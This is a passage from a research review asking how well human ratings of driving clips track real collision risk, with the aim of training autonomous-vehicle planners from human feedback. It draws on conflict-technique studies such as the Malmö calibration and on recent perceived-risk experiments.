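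### Instructions that reward progress

Raters may also favour assertive driving because they were asked to. In Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of unusual and difficult driving scenes, trained raters score each path, starting from 10 points. The safety criteria cover collisions and near misses, and the efficiency criteria cover hesitation, unnecessary lane changes, and over-reaction to distant or irrelevant road users. Raters deduct one point for a minor efficiency fault or unnecessary braking.

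Whether braking was needed depends on what might have happened. If a car slows beside a parked van and nobody steps out, the car can look hesitant, and a rater following the scoring guide may take a point off. If a planner trained on such scores drives assertively, the cause may be the guide rather than the raters' preferences.

In other studies, annotators judge only driving style. For *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), five professional annotators picked the path that better fitted a requested style. The paper is a retitled version of the one in which Li and colleagues trained a planner towards chosen styles. Overtaking was the main sign of an aggressive style. The answers show that annotators can recognise assertive driving, but not whether they approve of it.

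### Is smooth driving a taste or a sign of safety?

People may like smooth driving because it is pleasant and because it may suggest that the driver is in control, which makes smoothness harder to study than speed. Engineers measure smoothness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt.

In *PersonaDrive*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tried to vary urgency and ride comfort separately, so that a car could be fast and gentle or slow and rough. They generated nine driving styles for each scene by combining three levels of urgency with three of comfort. Twenty-one people viewed the paths from above, drawn as lines with a point every half second, and answered 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They largely agreed that the more urgent paths looked faster (averaging 4.81 on the urgency questions) and that the more comfortable ones looked smoother (4.68 on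 the comfort questions).

Lee and colleagues conclude that people saw the paths as smooth and safe, but none of the 15 questions was about safety. Only GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that screened the paths, scored smoothness and safety separately. We therefore can't tell from the human ratings whether people distinguish smoothness from safety.

In an earlier test, 13 people matched paths to the nine styles with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Each path came with a passenger's description of the trip, such as a parent rushing a badly burned child who could not bear any bumps, so participants could have worked out many of the answers from the descriptions.

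The simulated scores are more useful here. They measure, out of 100, how well the trained model's paths for each style avoided trouble.

| Urgency | Collision score: rough, medium, gentle | Time-to-collision score: rough, medium, gentle |
|---|---|---|
| High | 66.9, 74.6, 80.6 | 49.9, 56.9, 62.4 |
| Medium | 85.3, 91.2, 91.8 | 75.1, 83.7, 84.9 |
| Low | 86.3, 93.1, 91.0 | 76.0, 84.3, 85.0 |

The gentle style scored better than the rough one on both measures at every level of urgency. A rater who preferred gentle driving purely for comfort would therefore have picked the safer style most of the time, and one who took smoothness as a sign of safety would have been mostly right, at least about these paths. But the styles also differed in lane position, because the generator kept gentle cars centred and let rougher ones drift to the side.

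*Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* (Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2017) reports that drivers in a simulator tended either to follow closely with a lot of jerk or to hang back and drive smoothly. When distance and smoothness vary together like this, it is hard to learn from comparisons which one raters prefer. Suppose every pair sets a car 1 second behind the vehicle in front, with a jerk score of 2, against a car 3 seconds behind, with a jerk score of 1, and raters pick the smoother, more distant car 88% of the time. A reward of 1 point per second of gap and a penalty of 2 points per unit of jerk explain that result equally well. However, the second would not penalize a planner for tailgating smoothly.

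Some experiments vary one of these quantities deliberately. In *Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort*, nine people in a driving simulator reported more discomfort when the car followed at a short time gap (9.00 on average, against 5.89 at a longer one). In a braking scene the difference was about twice as large (11.56 against 5.11). A shorter gap is also more dangerous, so the experiment cannot show whether passengers were estimating danger or just disliked being close to the car in front.

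In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 participants continuously rated their comfort during automated drives in a calm or a dynamic style, with or without a pedestrian. The pedestrian made no difference to the lowest comfort rating in the calm style, but the dynamic style with a pedestrian produced the worst discomfort of any condition. Some participants said that seeing the calm car brake in good time made them trust it more.

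The discomfort seems to reflect a judgement of risk, because a dislike of rough driving alone would not obviously depend on who is standing in the road. But a car in the dynamic style may brake harder for a pedestrian, and the hard braking may account for the discomfort.

Other studies record what people associate with safety. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis suggesting that participants' "safe" scores fell with more jerk and rose with longer overtaking times, but cautions that the pattern may not extend beyond its scenario. One participant in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) wrote "Larger distance = safer perception", and another complained of abrupt speed changes and unpredictable driving. These comments suggest that people associate smoothness and distance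 with safety, but they do not show that this association, rather than comfort, determines which clip a person prefers.

Studies of driving style usually cannot separate the two either, because they change several things at once. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), people tried an aggressive car, a defensive car, one that copied their own driving and one that copied a stranger's. The researchers measured defensiveness by several features, including distance to other cars. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (2022), Peng, Merat and colleagues asked people to rate three styles for comfort and naturalness in a simulator that physically moved. These people could feel jolts that someone watching a clip cannot, so the results may overstate how much smoothness matters when people compare clips.

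None of these experiments varies jerk, speed or gap while holding collision risk fixed, and none shows whether people prefer smooth driving for its own sake or because they believe it is safe.

Researchers could do both in a simulator by repeating each drive many thousands of times, varying what the other road users do, and choosing smooth and jerky clips with equal crash rates. They would tell half the raters that the two cars crash equally often and tell the other half nothing. If both groups prefer the smooth clip equally strongly, the preference is a taste for smoothness. If the preference is weaker among raters who were told, part of it was a belief about safety. With one answer per person, about 160 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a drop from 70% to 55% in the share who prefer the smooth clip.

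The clips would need careful design, because changing one quantity can alter how viewers perceive another. In *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving*, viewers of racing videos misjudged a car's speed, and their errors depended partly on its distance from the car in front. Shortening the gap in a clip may therefore change how fast the car appears to be going.

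## Near misses on film: human ratings against measurements

Researchers who train planners usually ask people which drive is better. For decades, traffic engineers have asked people how dangerous a near miss was, which is much closer to asking about collision risk. They have also measured many of the same near misses, so we can check people's ratings against those measurements.

### Why engineers wanted ratings

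Crash counts have other problems besides rarity. Grayson, Hydén and colleagues (1984), in *The Malmö study*, add that only some crashes are recorded, that the records contain little about what the road users did, and that the junction can change before enough crashes have been collected. In 1967, Perkins and Harris began counting conflicts instead, which they identified mainly by evasive actions such as braking and swerving. The idea, as Laureshyn (2016) explains it, is that traffic consists of many small events whose severity is related to how often they happen, so engineers can count the common, milder ones to estimate the rare, serious ones.

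Counting alone did not work well. Most American studies after 1967 looked for brake lights and lane changes, but brake lights also come on in ordinary stops, so someone had to judge how serious each event was. A person at the kerb could do this immediately, while measuring it from film was slow. In 1983, Dutch researchers plotted road users' positions on video stills, four for each second of film, and needed about 36 hours to process 132 events of 16 seconds each, roughly 60 times the length of the footage.

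A trained observer writes down the time of the conflict, who was involved, a severity rating and a sketch of the paths, with notes on braking, stopping or skidding. Countries had different rules for rating severity. Swedish observers estimated speed and distance at the moment somebody started to brake or swerve, and used them to work out the time to collision (the time left before impact if nobody changed course). They rated a conflict as serious if this time was below 1.5 seconds. For a driver who starts to brake 18 metres from a cyclist's path, the time is 1.3 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour, which is serious, and 2.2 seconds at 30 kilometres an hour, which is not. British observers combined the time before the possible collision, the type and force of the evasive action, and the distance left at the end. The American, German and Austrian teams judged severity from their overall impression.

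### Steady ratings and moderate agreement

For *The traffic conflict technique* (1984), two groups of people rated the severity of filmed conflicts, and each person rated the same conflicts three times. The researchers also had an objective measure of each conflict's severity.

The ratings were very reliable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 both between people and with their own earlier ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Validity was lower, with correlations of only 0.43 to 0.66 between the ratings and the objective measure.

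To see what this would mean for someone comparing two clips, we can convert a correlation r into the share of pairs that both scales put in the same order:

share of pairs in the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula gives 50% when r is 0, the same as a coin toss, and 100% when r is 1. If we picked two of the filmed conflicts at random, the ratings and the objective measure would agree about which was worse in roughly 64% of cases for an r of 0.43, and 73% for an r of 0.66. Two sets of ratings would agree with each other in 81% to 95% of cases.

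The formula assumes that the two scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and they are related along a straight line. Real scores rarely fit this exactly, so the percentages are approximate. For example, ratings on a short scale produce ties, and a time to collision can't be negative. The percentages also assume that a person comparing two clips would choose the one they would have rated higher on its own.

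Under the same assumption, we can calculate how agreement depends on the difference between two conflicts. The table gives this difference in standard deviations of the objective measure, where one standard deviation is a typical distance from the average conflict.

| Difference between the two conflicts | Agreement if r = 0.43 | Agreement if r = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 57% | 62% |
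| 1 | 63% | 73% |
| 2 | 75% | 89% |
| 3 | 84% | 97% |

Ratings will therefore mostly match measurements when people compare an alarming near miss with a mild one, but will often differ from them when the two near misses are similar. That matters for planners because two candidate paths through the same scene often differ only slightly. However, the film contained only conflicts. Including ordinary driving would have made the events more varied and probably raised the correlations.

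Inconsistent raters explain only a small part of why the correlations are moderate. A standard correction for inconsistency divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability. Using the lowest reliability, 0.82, it raises the two agreement figures from 64% to 66% and from 73% to 76%. Most of the disagreement between the ratings and the objective measure remains because the raters were consistently judging something that overlaps with that measure but isn't the same. Averaging over more raters would not remove this disagreement.

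### Engineers and lay people

Earlier work had shown that untrained people could judge the danger of filmed conflicts reliably. Kruysse and Wijlhuizen (1992), in *Why are experts not better in judging the danger of filmed traffic*, compared lay people with traffic engineers trained to evaluate and improve road safety and found the two groups equally reliable. They concluded that both groups used the same concept of danger.

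Raters don't need an engineering degree to give consistent answers, which helps anyone who hires them online. But experts may not be able to supply the correct answers. If engineers and lay people share a concept of danger, they may also make the same mistakes, and agreement between the groups would not reveal them.

In a further experiment, Kruysse and Wijlhuizen found that the engineers did not judge conflicts by the aspects they themselves called important. This matters for *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, which asks raters a follow-up question about the reason for their choice. If trained engineers can't accurately report what they base their judgements of danger on, ordinary raters may not be able to either, and the program would then learn from reasons that played no part in the choice.

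The judgements were also only weakly related to violations of traffic rules. That may well be sensible, since a driver can legally turn across a cyclist's path with a metre to spare, and another can cross a solid line on an empty road. But it means that a planner can't rely on danger ratings to enforce the rules.

*Microscopic behaviour analysis using video recordings* (Yastremska-Kravchenko, 2025), a thesis on filmed traffic, describes two studies in which Kruysse (1991, 1992) also examined when people form their opinions. They usually did so early in a conflict, especially when somebody began to brake or swerve. Their opinions were hard to tie to any single factor such as speed, distance or braking force. People seemed to judge the danger of the situation as a whole.

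### Eight teams at three junctions

Films that contain only conflicts don't test whether people can spot dangerous moments, because somebody has already picked them out. In 1983, an international committee of conflict researchers tested both spotting and rating conflicts in the Swedish city of Malmö. The organisers considered sending films to the teams but decided against it because most teams normally worked on the street. Instead, teams from Austria, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Great Britain, Sweden and the United States stood at the same three junctions at the same times, for about 47 hours over nine days. They therefore rated events they had seen live and only once. Cameras filmed the junctions so that Dutch researchers could measure some of the events later.

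The teams disagreed widely about what counted as a conflict. Together the eight teams recorded 973, but the British team recorded 387 and the Swedish team only 93. On average, fewer than two teams recorded each conflict, and only 111 were recorded by four or more.

Some of this disagreement has little to do with perception. Several teams included very minor events that they would normally have ignored. The French observers had no training with bicycles, which were rare where they worked, and the Austrian observers covered only part of each junction at a time.

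The teams agreed better about severity. Grayson and colleagues found a common pattern in the scores, a single severity scale to which every team contributed even though their rules were quite different. The scale accounted for about 42% of the variation in the teams' scores. Kraay (1985) concludes in *An international study on the calibration of traffic conflict techniques* that observers have more trouble detecting conflicts than rating them, and that teams largely agreed on the severity of the conflicts they had recorded. One piece of evidence is that the events a team failed to record were spread across the whole severity scale rather than concentrated at the mild end.

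The agreement on severity is less impressive than it sounds, because 79% of all the ratings fell in the lowest severity category, which left little to disagree about. I calculated that share by adding up the teams' published totals.

Two teams that recorded the same event would often have given it matching ratings simply because both used the bottom of their scale. When not recording an event also counted as an answer, the correlations between pairs of teams were only 0.11 to 0.53.

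A person comparing two driving clips also has to notice a near miss before judging it, as Pohl's cyclist showed. Near misses are much easier to spot in a clip of a few seconds than in hours of busy traffic, so the Malmö counts exaggerate how often people comparing clips would overlook one. But the high reliabilities from 1984 don't account for overlooked near misses, because those raters knew that every film showed a conflict.

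The observers' judgments may also have shifted over time. At the junction with the most conflicts, the teams together recorded 34 an hour on the first day, 29 on the second and 22 on the third. Grayson and colleagues could not tell whether the observers had grown used to the junction or the traffic had changed, because the teams watched at different hours each day.

### What the Malmö ratings followed

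The Dutch researchers measured 117 of the more serious events. The correlation between the teams' common severity score and the shortest time to collision was −0.46, negative because a shorter time means more danger. By the formula above, the score and the time would rank about 65% of pairs the same way, close to the lower figure from 1984.

Grayson and colleagues then fitted a curve instead of a straight line, and the correlation rose to 0.60. The curve was roughly logarithmic, so a drop from 1 second to half a second raised the severity score more than a drop from 3 seconds to 2.5. They also tried other measurements, alone and together.

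| Measurements used | Correlation with the teams' common severity score |
|---|---|
| Type of road users involved | 0.41 |
| Shortest distance | 0.55 |
| Time to collision | 0.60 |
| Type and distance | 0.60 |
| Time to collision and distance | 0.63 |
| Time to collision and type | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.68 |

Time to collision correlated more closely with observers' severity ratings when combined with the type of road user involved than when combined with distance. Observers rated conflicts that involved pedestrians as the most severe and conflicts among cars and lorries as the least severe. The correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Grayson and colleagues fitted and tested the curves on the same small set of events.

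Post-encroachment time, the usual measure for crossing paths, had almost no relation to the ratings. It was undefined in 43 of the 117 events, mostly because somebody had stopped. Time to collision was missing from 14 events because the road users were not on a collision course, and Kraay notes that some of these felt like real near misses to the people watching.

Events that the teams rated as severe all had a short time to collision, but many events with a short time got mild ratings. The Swedish team's results follow the same pattern. Only 9% of the conflicts they recorded had a measured time above 1.5 seconds, but they left out about half of the events below 1.5 seconds. Part of the reason is that they estimated the time left at the moment braking or swerving began, and it often got shorter afterwards.

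Another reason, Kraay suggests, is that observers cared who would arrive first. A cyclist riding towards the side of a passing car and a car driving towards a cyclist can have the same time to collision, but most of us would worry more about the car driving towards the cyclist.

### Choosing the more dangerous of two films

In one study in Yastremska-Kravchenko's thesis, people compared pairs of films, which is closer to the way planners learn. The films showed 107 encounters at junctions in Sweden, Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Spain. In each, a cyclist rode straight on through a green light while a turning vehicle crossed the cyclist's path. The researchers chose the films by hand to cover normal encounters, slight conflicts and near-accidents in which somebody had to act suddenly.

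Eight traffic safety experts and ten other people each received links to 60 randomly generated pairs of films and said which film in each pair seemed more dangerous. They could rewatch the films and could answer that the two seemed similar.

The answers of experts and non-experts did not differ significantly, which fits Kruysse and Wijlhuizen's result. But the groups were so small that even if all eight experts had chosen the same film in a pair and only six of the ten others had, the difference for that pair would not have been significant (p = 0.09).

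The researchers worked out each road user's path from the films and used the paths to calculate many measurements at several moments in the encounter. Some describe proximity, such as the time or distance left before the paths met. Others describe how severe a collision would have been, such as speed, kinetic energy and the change in each person's speed on impact. They then fitted logistic regressions to predict people's answers from these measurements.

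Yastremska-Kravchenko, Laureshyn and colleagues report in *What constitutes traffic event severity in terms of human danger perception* that proximity and potential consequences both mattered to how severe an event seemed. Conditions at the start of the evasive action gave the most important information about perceived severity.

The timing of braking may account for some of the disagreement between ratings and the shortest time to collision. Suppose two drivers turn towards a cyclist, and in both cases the time to collision falls to a minimum of 1 second. One driver starts braking when the time to collision is 3 seconds and rolls gently up to the crossing. The other notices the cyclist when it is 1.2 seconds and brakes hard. A rater who judges by when braking began will see these as two very different events.

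The study shows what people respond to when they judge danger, but not whether they are right, because the regressions predict people's answers rather than crashes. It also covers only one manoeuvre. Because the clips were paired at random, some comparisons must have been easy, with a calm crossing beside a near-accident.

### When a rating and a measurement disagree

Time to collision is only a stand-in for collision risk, so when a rater disagrees with it, either may be wrong. The 64% and 73% therefore don't measure the share of pairs that raters get right.

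Raters have good reason to disagree with time to collision when the consequences of a crash would differ. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car hits another road user at a relative speed of 40 kilometres an hour, and the two move on together after the impact. If the other road user is a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 38 kilometres an hour and the car's by about 2. If it is a second car of the same weight, each car's speed changes by 20, and seat belts and a metal shell protect the people inside. If the time to collision is the same, the near miss with the cyclist is worse on any measure of risk that counts injuries. This seems to be why the Malmö observers, who rated pedestrian conflicts as most severe, disagreed with time to collision.

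Raters also seem to recognise when a close encounter is under control. Yastremska-Kravchenko reviews a 2021 study of cyclists and turning vehicles in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, in which a low limit on time to collision picked out the severe conflicts but with 95% false alarms. In the false alarms, the cyclist and driver had seen each other well in advance and adjusted their speed and path. However, observers judged which conflicts were severe, so the false alarms are disagreements between time to collision and the observers, and they count against time to collision only if the observers were right.

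Some arithmetic shows how little a correlation with a stand-in can settle. If we know how strongly time to collision correlates with true risk, and how strongly ratings correlate with time to collision, the correlation between ratings and true risk must lie within certain limits:

ar − √((1 − a²)(1 − r²)) ≤ correlation of ratings with risk ≤ ar + √((1 − a²)(1 − r²)).

Nobody knows how strongly time to collision correlates with true risk. If that correlation is 0.7, and ratings correlate with time to collision at 0.66, the ratings' correlation with true risk could be anywhere from −0.07 to almost 1, so the raters could be useless or nearly perfect. If time to collision correlates with true risk at 0.9 instead, the range narrows to between 0.27 and 0.92, which rules out useless raters. To learn more, researchers have to compare ratings with crashes.

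Yastremska-Kravchenko describes one such comparison, by Svensson in 1992, with data from several hundred junctions. Svensson tried various ways of choosing which conflicts to count, some using limits on time to collision and speed and one using observers' ratings of danger. The conflicts chosen by danger ratings correlated most strongly with police-recorded crashes. This is the best evidence in this section that people perceive something about collision risk that time to collision misses.

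This correlation between junctions does not yet show that people can compare clips, because busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes regardless of who rates them. Observers could be good at finding dangerous junctions but poor at judging which of two similar near misses was more dangerous. Yastremska-Kravchenko also finds none of the attempts to validate conflict measures against crashes truly convincing.

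Conflict counts can mislead, as in a small example from three junctions in Malmö. The junction with traffic lights had the fewest conflicts, about 12 an hour, but averaged 7 crashes a year, compared with 20 conflicts an hour and 4.2 crashes a year at a junction without lights. Three junctions are too few to prove anything, and the crash average for the junction with lights is based on little data because the lights were only two years old.

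The question people were asked matters too. Someone who can tell which of two near misses was more dangerous may still prefer that drive because it was quicker. These results show how well people judge danger when asked about it, and a planner benefits from that ability only if its raters are asked a similar question.

Even then, raters who judge by braking and swerving will miss some of the worst cases. Cameras at Malmö recorded three minor collisions, and nobody tried to avoid any of them. One happened because a waiting car pulled away. In German crash records that Yastremska-Kravchenko cites, the driver did not brake in at least 30% of car-pedestrian collisions. A clip that stopped a second or two before such a collision might show a car driving smoothly.

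## What raises a viewer's sense of risk

When people watch filmed near misses, their judgments of the danger match one another's much better than they match time to collision. Something in the film must be influencing those judgments, and if it isn't what causes crashes, a planner trained on them will learn to avoid the wrong things.

### Gap, speed and braking

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, scripted 105 motorway events in a simulator to vary likely risk cues separately. In some events, the vehicle ahead of an automated car braked hard. In others, a vehicle merged in front and then braked, a vehicle moved across from the next lane, or the automated car itself merged into dense traffic. They cut each event into six-second clips. Viewers watched the clips in order and rated the most dangerous moment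 in each from 0 to 10.

Of the 2,341 people who started, 2,164 finished at a plausible speed, each giving 84 ratings. The researchers then dropped a person's ratings for an event if their correlation with the group's average pattern was below 0.3. This removed about 22% of the ratings and left 141,628. The filter excluded ratings from people who weren't watching, but also from people who saw the danger at a different moment, so the remaining ratings probably agree more than the public's would.

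In three of the four kinds of event, the scripts combined gaps of 5, 15 or 25 metres with speeds of 80, 100 or 120 kilometres an hour and braking of 2, 5 or 8 metres per second squared. The table gives eta squared, an effect size from 0 to 1 that grows as a factor accounts for more of the variation in ratings.

| Event | Gap | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 0.321 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
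| Vehicle merges in front, then brakes | 0.169 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Automated car merges | 0.136 | 0.018 | 0.005 |

Distance also mattered most when a vehicle moved across from the next lane (0.052, against 0.005 for the way it moved sideways).

A short gap is dangerous, and so is hard braking by the vehicle in front. If the car behind never reacts, they collide after √(2 × gap ÷ braking rate) seconds.

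| Gap | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.2 s | 1.4 s | 1.1 s |
| 15 m | 3.9 s | 2.4 s | 1.9 s |
| 25 m | 5.0 s | 3.2 s | 2.5 s |

Starting from the mildest case, cutting the gap to 5 metres leaves 2.2 seconds, and raising the braking to 8 leaves 2.5 seconds. By this measure the two changes are almost equally dangerous, yet in the hard-braking events the effect size for the gap was about fifty times that for braking.

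Viewers cared more about braking than the comparison suggests. They could see the gap throughout an event, while the braking took up only part of it, and the automated car did react. Viewers may still give braking too little weight, but He and colleagues did not compare the ratings with any objective measure of risk, so their data are not enough to tell whether viewers do.

### Turning single ratings into a curve

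A six-second clip can contain a calm stretch and a fright, and one rating covers both. He and colleagues estimated how perceived risk rose and fell within each event. They assumed that each scripted moment, such as the start of braking, sets off a response that climbs quickly and fades slowly, and they added these responses to a baseline. They fixed the shape of the response beforehand, using 25 people in a driving simulator who had squeezed a handset harder as they felt more at risk. They then fitted the height of each response, the baseline and the speed of recovery to the ratings, under the condition that

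rating of a clip ≈ highest point of the curve during that clip.

For example, suppose the vehicle ahead starts to brake one second before the second clip ends, and viewers rate the second clip 5 and the third 7. Suppose also that the response to braking reaches 68% of its full height after one second, peaks after two and has almost faded after seven. If the response rises 6 points from a baseline of 1, its highest point is 5.1 in the second clip and 7 in the third, close to the viewers' ratings.

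The researchers tested the method on nine simulator events they had not used for calibration. They reduced each continuous recording to its maximum in each six-second stretch plus its first and last values, then rebuilt the curve from these values. The rebuilt curves differed from the recordings by an average of 0.29 points on the 10-point scale, with a mean rank correlation of 0.72. But all nine events involved a vehicle merging and then braking.

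He and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements, and measured how much each input contributed to its predictions. They sorted the inputs into conflict cues, such as relative speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash, and stability cues, such as spacing and the car's own speed. At medium levels of perceived risk, conflict cues had 58% of the influence while the curve was rising and 43% while it was steady. Stability cues regained influence as the curve fell.

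This fits the idea that people first notice a threat and then check whether there is room again. But part of the pattern may come from the method. The curve starts to climb when a vehicle is scripted to brake or change lanes, which is also when relative speed and braking demand change. A network would therefore link the climb to those cues even if viewers had been watching something else.

### What one verdict per clip leaves out

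Two of the hard-braking clips had nearly the same estimated peak in perceived risk, so a viewer asked about the worst moment would rate them almost the same. In one, the automated car followed closely throughout, and perceived risk both peaked at and averaged 5.41. In the other, the vehicle ahead braked, and perceived risk peaked at 5.11 but averaged only 2.78.

Collision risk depends on how long the danger lasts as well as on its peak. While the chance of a crash stays small, it is roughly the sum of the chances in each second. If close following carries a one-in-a-million chance of a crash per second, six seconds of it carry a chance of about six in a million. Viewers who judge by the peak could therefore give the same verdict on a planner that follows closely all day as on one that does so for a moment.

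He and colleagues told viewers to rate the worst moment, so the result does not prove that people ignore duration without that instruction. Older research they cite suggests that people often do. People tend to judge a past experience by its most striking moments and give little weight to how long it lasted. Under one version, the peak-end rule, they roughly average the worst moment and the last.

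If raters judge driving clips this way, where the clips end can change which drive seems safer. Suppose the danger in one drive climbs to 8 and falls to 2 by the end, while in another it stays at 6. The averages of the highest and final danger levels are 5 and 6, so the first drive seems safer. If both clips stop when the first drive is at its worst, the averages become 8 and 6, and the second seems safer. In Knox and colleagues' example of two cars near a brick wall, a cut could change what a reward formula adds up, whereas here it changes what the viewer remembers.

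### Knowing how it ended

Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, tested how seeing the outcome affects viewers' ratings. They collected videos that drivers had uploaded of their cars' automated systems causing "micro accidents", their term for minor but abnormal events such as sudden braking, swaying in the lane or a wrong lane change. They made two versions of each of 40 videos, one complete and one that stopped 0.4 seconds before the event, roughly the time a driver needs to perceive a risk. Each participant watched one video, and 421 gave usable answers.

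People who saw the event rated the situation's risk 4.61 out of 7, and people who saw the cut version rated it 4.01 (p = 0.006). The increase varied a lot from video to video. The reported figures fit a paired test on the 40 videos. If that was the test used, the differences had a standard deviation of about 1.3, and roughly a third of the videos would have shown no increase. But each version had only about five raters, so much of that variation is probably noise.

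Some of the increase is also reasonable, because a viewer who sees a car swerve learns that it is more likely than most to swerve again. Viewers of the cut version also had to think about the probability and seriousness of an emergency before they rated the riskiness, whereas the others rated the riskiness first.

Outcomes that depend on luck bias comparisons between clips. Suppose two clips show the same turn across a cyclist's path with the same gap, and the cyclist wobbles in only one of them. The turns were equally risky, but viewers will tend to judge the one with the wobble as riskier. This bias might even out over many pairs for common events, but it cannot for rare ones, because a manoeuvre that ends in a crash once in 10,000 times produces 9,999 clips without a crash. If harmless endings lower viewers' sense of risk as bad ones raise it, knowing the outcome nearly always makes risky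 driving look safer. Xiang and colleagues did not test uneventful endings, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Researchers could stop both clips before the outcome, but viewers would then have to anticipate it. Only 61 of the 189 people who saw a video cut before the outcome expected a micro accident. Every cut video led up to one, so we can't tell how many of the 61 had spotted a sign of the accident and how many would have expected one in any video. Including uneventful videos would have shown this.

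Viewers of the cut versions also rated how likely an emergency was and how dangerous it would be. Their overall risk ratings were linked much more closely to danger (beta = 0.770) than to likelihood (beta = 0.299), where each beta is a regression weight that accounts for the other rating. Severity-weighted collision risk is likelihood times harm, so halving either should halve it. A rater who mostly considers harm will overrate an unlikely disaster and underrate a scrape that happens every week. But people who favor the high end of a scale tend to do so on every question, which alone can produce links between such ratings.

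Viewers also took cues from inside the car. They thought an emergency was more likely when the car's screen showed that the car had misread the lane lines (4.78) than when it showed no error (3.94). People who saw the complete videos rated riskiness slightly higher when the driver had intervened (4.65) than when the driver had not (4.47). Animated clips made for comparisons usually show neither a screen nor a driver.

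### Ratings made while the film runs

When viewers rate risk continuously as they watch, they don't have to rely on memory. Huang, Yang and Hu (2025), in *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, showed 113 clips of real driving to 20 people on three screens that imitated the view from a car. Each clip played only while the viewer held down a key from 1 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). The researchers then trained the same kind of neural network on different descriptions of the traffic to see which best predicted the ratings.

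Inverse time to collision did worst, with an F1 score of 0.58. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a score of 1 means perfect prediction. Two formulas that also use other properties of the traffic, such as the kind of road user, scored 0.78 and 0.75, and the researchers' own formula scored 0.88. Time to collision leaves out the many road users in ordinary traffic who are not on course to hit the car.

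Huang and colleagues treated a rating as correct only where enough viewers agreed, which left 775 of 4,446 moments (17%). On these, the network chose the right risk level 87.91% of the time. Plain training on all the ratings gave 67.79%. Only six moments in the test set counted as risky, and the researchers expanded them to 184 by generating artificial variations. The study is therefore good evidence about how people recognise calm traffic but weak evidence about how they recognise danger.

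In *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (Yang, Huang and Hu, 2025), 42 people rated about 24 minutes of film in a similar way, and 40 of them gave valid data. Their ratings had a clear statistical link with acceleration (p = 0.0045) and a weaker one with speed (p = 0.092), although the researchers had reminded viewers to consider speed. Risk in front of the car mattered most, then risk at the sides, then risk behind.

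Yang and colleagues suggest that reducing acceleration, rather than simply slowing down, might lower perceived risk while keeping the car efficient. This may help calm passengers, but it could be bad advice for reducing collision risk, because a car that passes a parked van at a steady 50 kilometres an hour is dangerous without accelerating at all. Viewers of the film may also have responded to the events that made the car brake, rather than to the braking itself. A preference for smooth driving would also produce a link between acceleration and perceived risk.

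### Why faster pictures looked safer

Jim Hoogmoed, then a master's student at Delft University of Technology, had 1,918 people rate the risk in still images taken by a car on German roads (*Human driver risk perception model*, 2021). Each person rated up to 100 of the 210 images. The faster the car had been going, the less risky people found the picture. In a regression on eight properties of the scene, speed had by far the largest weight (−3.8, compared with 1.6 for the number of visible brake lights).

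This is probably because drivers go fast where the road is clear. Viewers gave the lowest risk ratings to an empty road with a good view, and the highest to scenes with several road users whose intentions were unclear. The picture rated third-riskiest showed a garbage truck at a corner, where it was hard to tell whether the camera car was turning or waiting. In He and colleagues' events, where speed did not depend on how busy the road was, the network predicted more perceived risk at higher speeds when spacing was the same.

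This matters for the choice of training data. When both clips in a pair show the same scene, an empty road can't make the faster clip look safer. But if people score single clips from many scenes, a program that uses speed but has no good measure of clutter will learn to rate faster driving as safer.

Hoogmoed also tried to predict the ratings with a theoretical model that added up three factors from the literature: the kinds of road user present, how imminent a threat they were, and how deadly that type of road is. The table converts each correlation with the crowd's average rating into pairs of pictures, using the approximate formula from the near-miss ratings.

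| Model | Correlation with ratings | Pairs in the same order as the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the literature | 0.28 | 59% |
| Same ingredients, tuned weights | 0.57 | 69% |
| Regression on eight properties of the scene | 0.70 | 75% |

The low figure of 0.28 may reflect problems with the model as well as the viewers' judgments. As printed, the imminence term divides the distance to a road user by the car's speed and squares the result, so it grows as the road user gets farther away. With the widest tuning limits, the term's weight fell to zero. Tuning also gave trams a strongly negative weight, which Hoogmoed attributes to having few pictures of them.

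The road-type ingredient also had the wrong sign. Hoogmoed used Dutch figures, in which rural roads and motorways had about 4.4 times as many deaths per kilometre of road as municipal streets, but viewers found city and residential streets riskier. The viewers may have been right, because those figures don't account for traffic. If rural roads and motorways carry more than 4.4 times as many cars per kilometre of road, which seems likely, they have fewer deaths per kilometre driven.

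Whatever the participants were judging, their average ratings were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.98 between two halves of the participants. But the median participant correlated at only 0.43 with the others, enough to order about 64% of pairs the same way they did. *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision* (de Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same research group, had 1,378 participants, and the summary of its supplementary data gives the same reliability of 0.98. The average rating from hundreds of people can thus be very stable even if they take speed as a sign of safety.

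### Reading speed and time from a screen

Viewers might neglect speed and braking because they think these cues don't matter, or because they can't see them well. None of these rating studies asked people to estimate a speed or a time to collision, so the ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The geometry of a scene determines what visual information is available to viewers.

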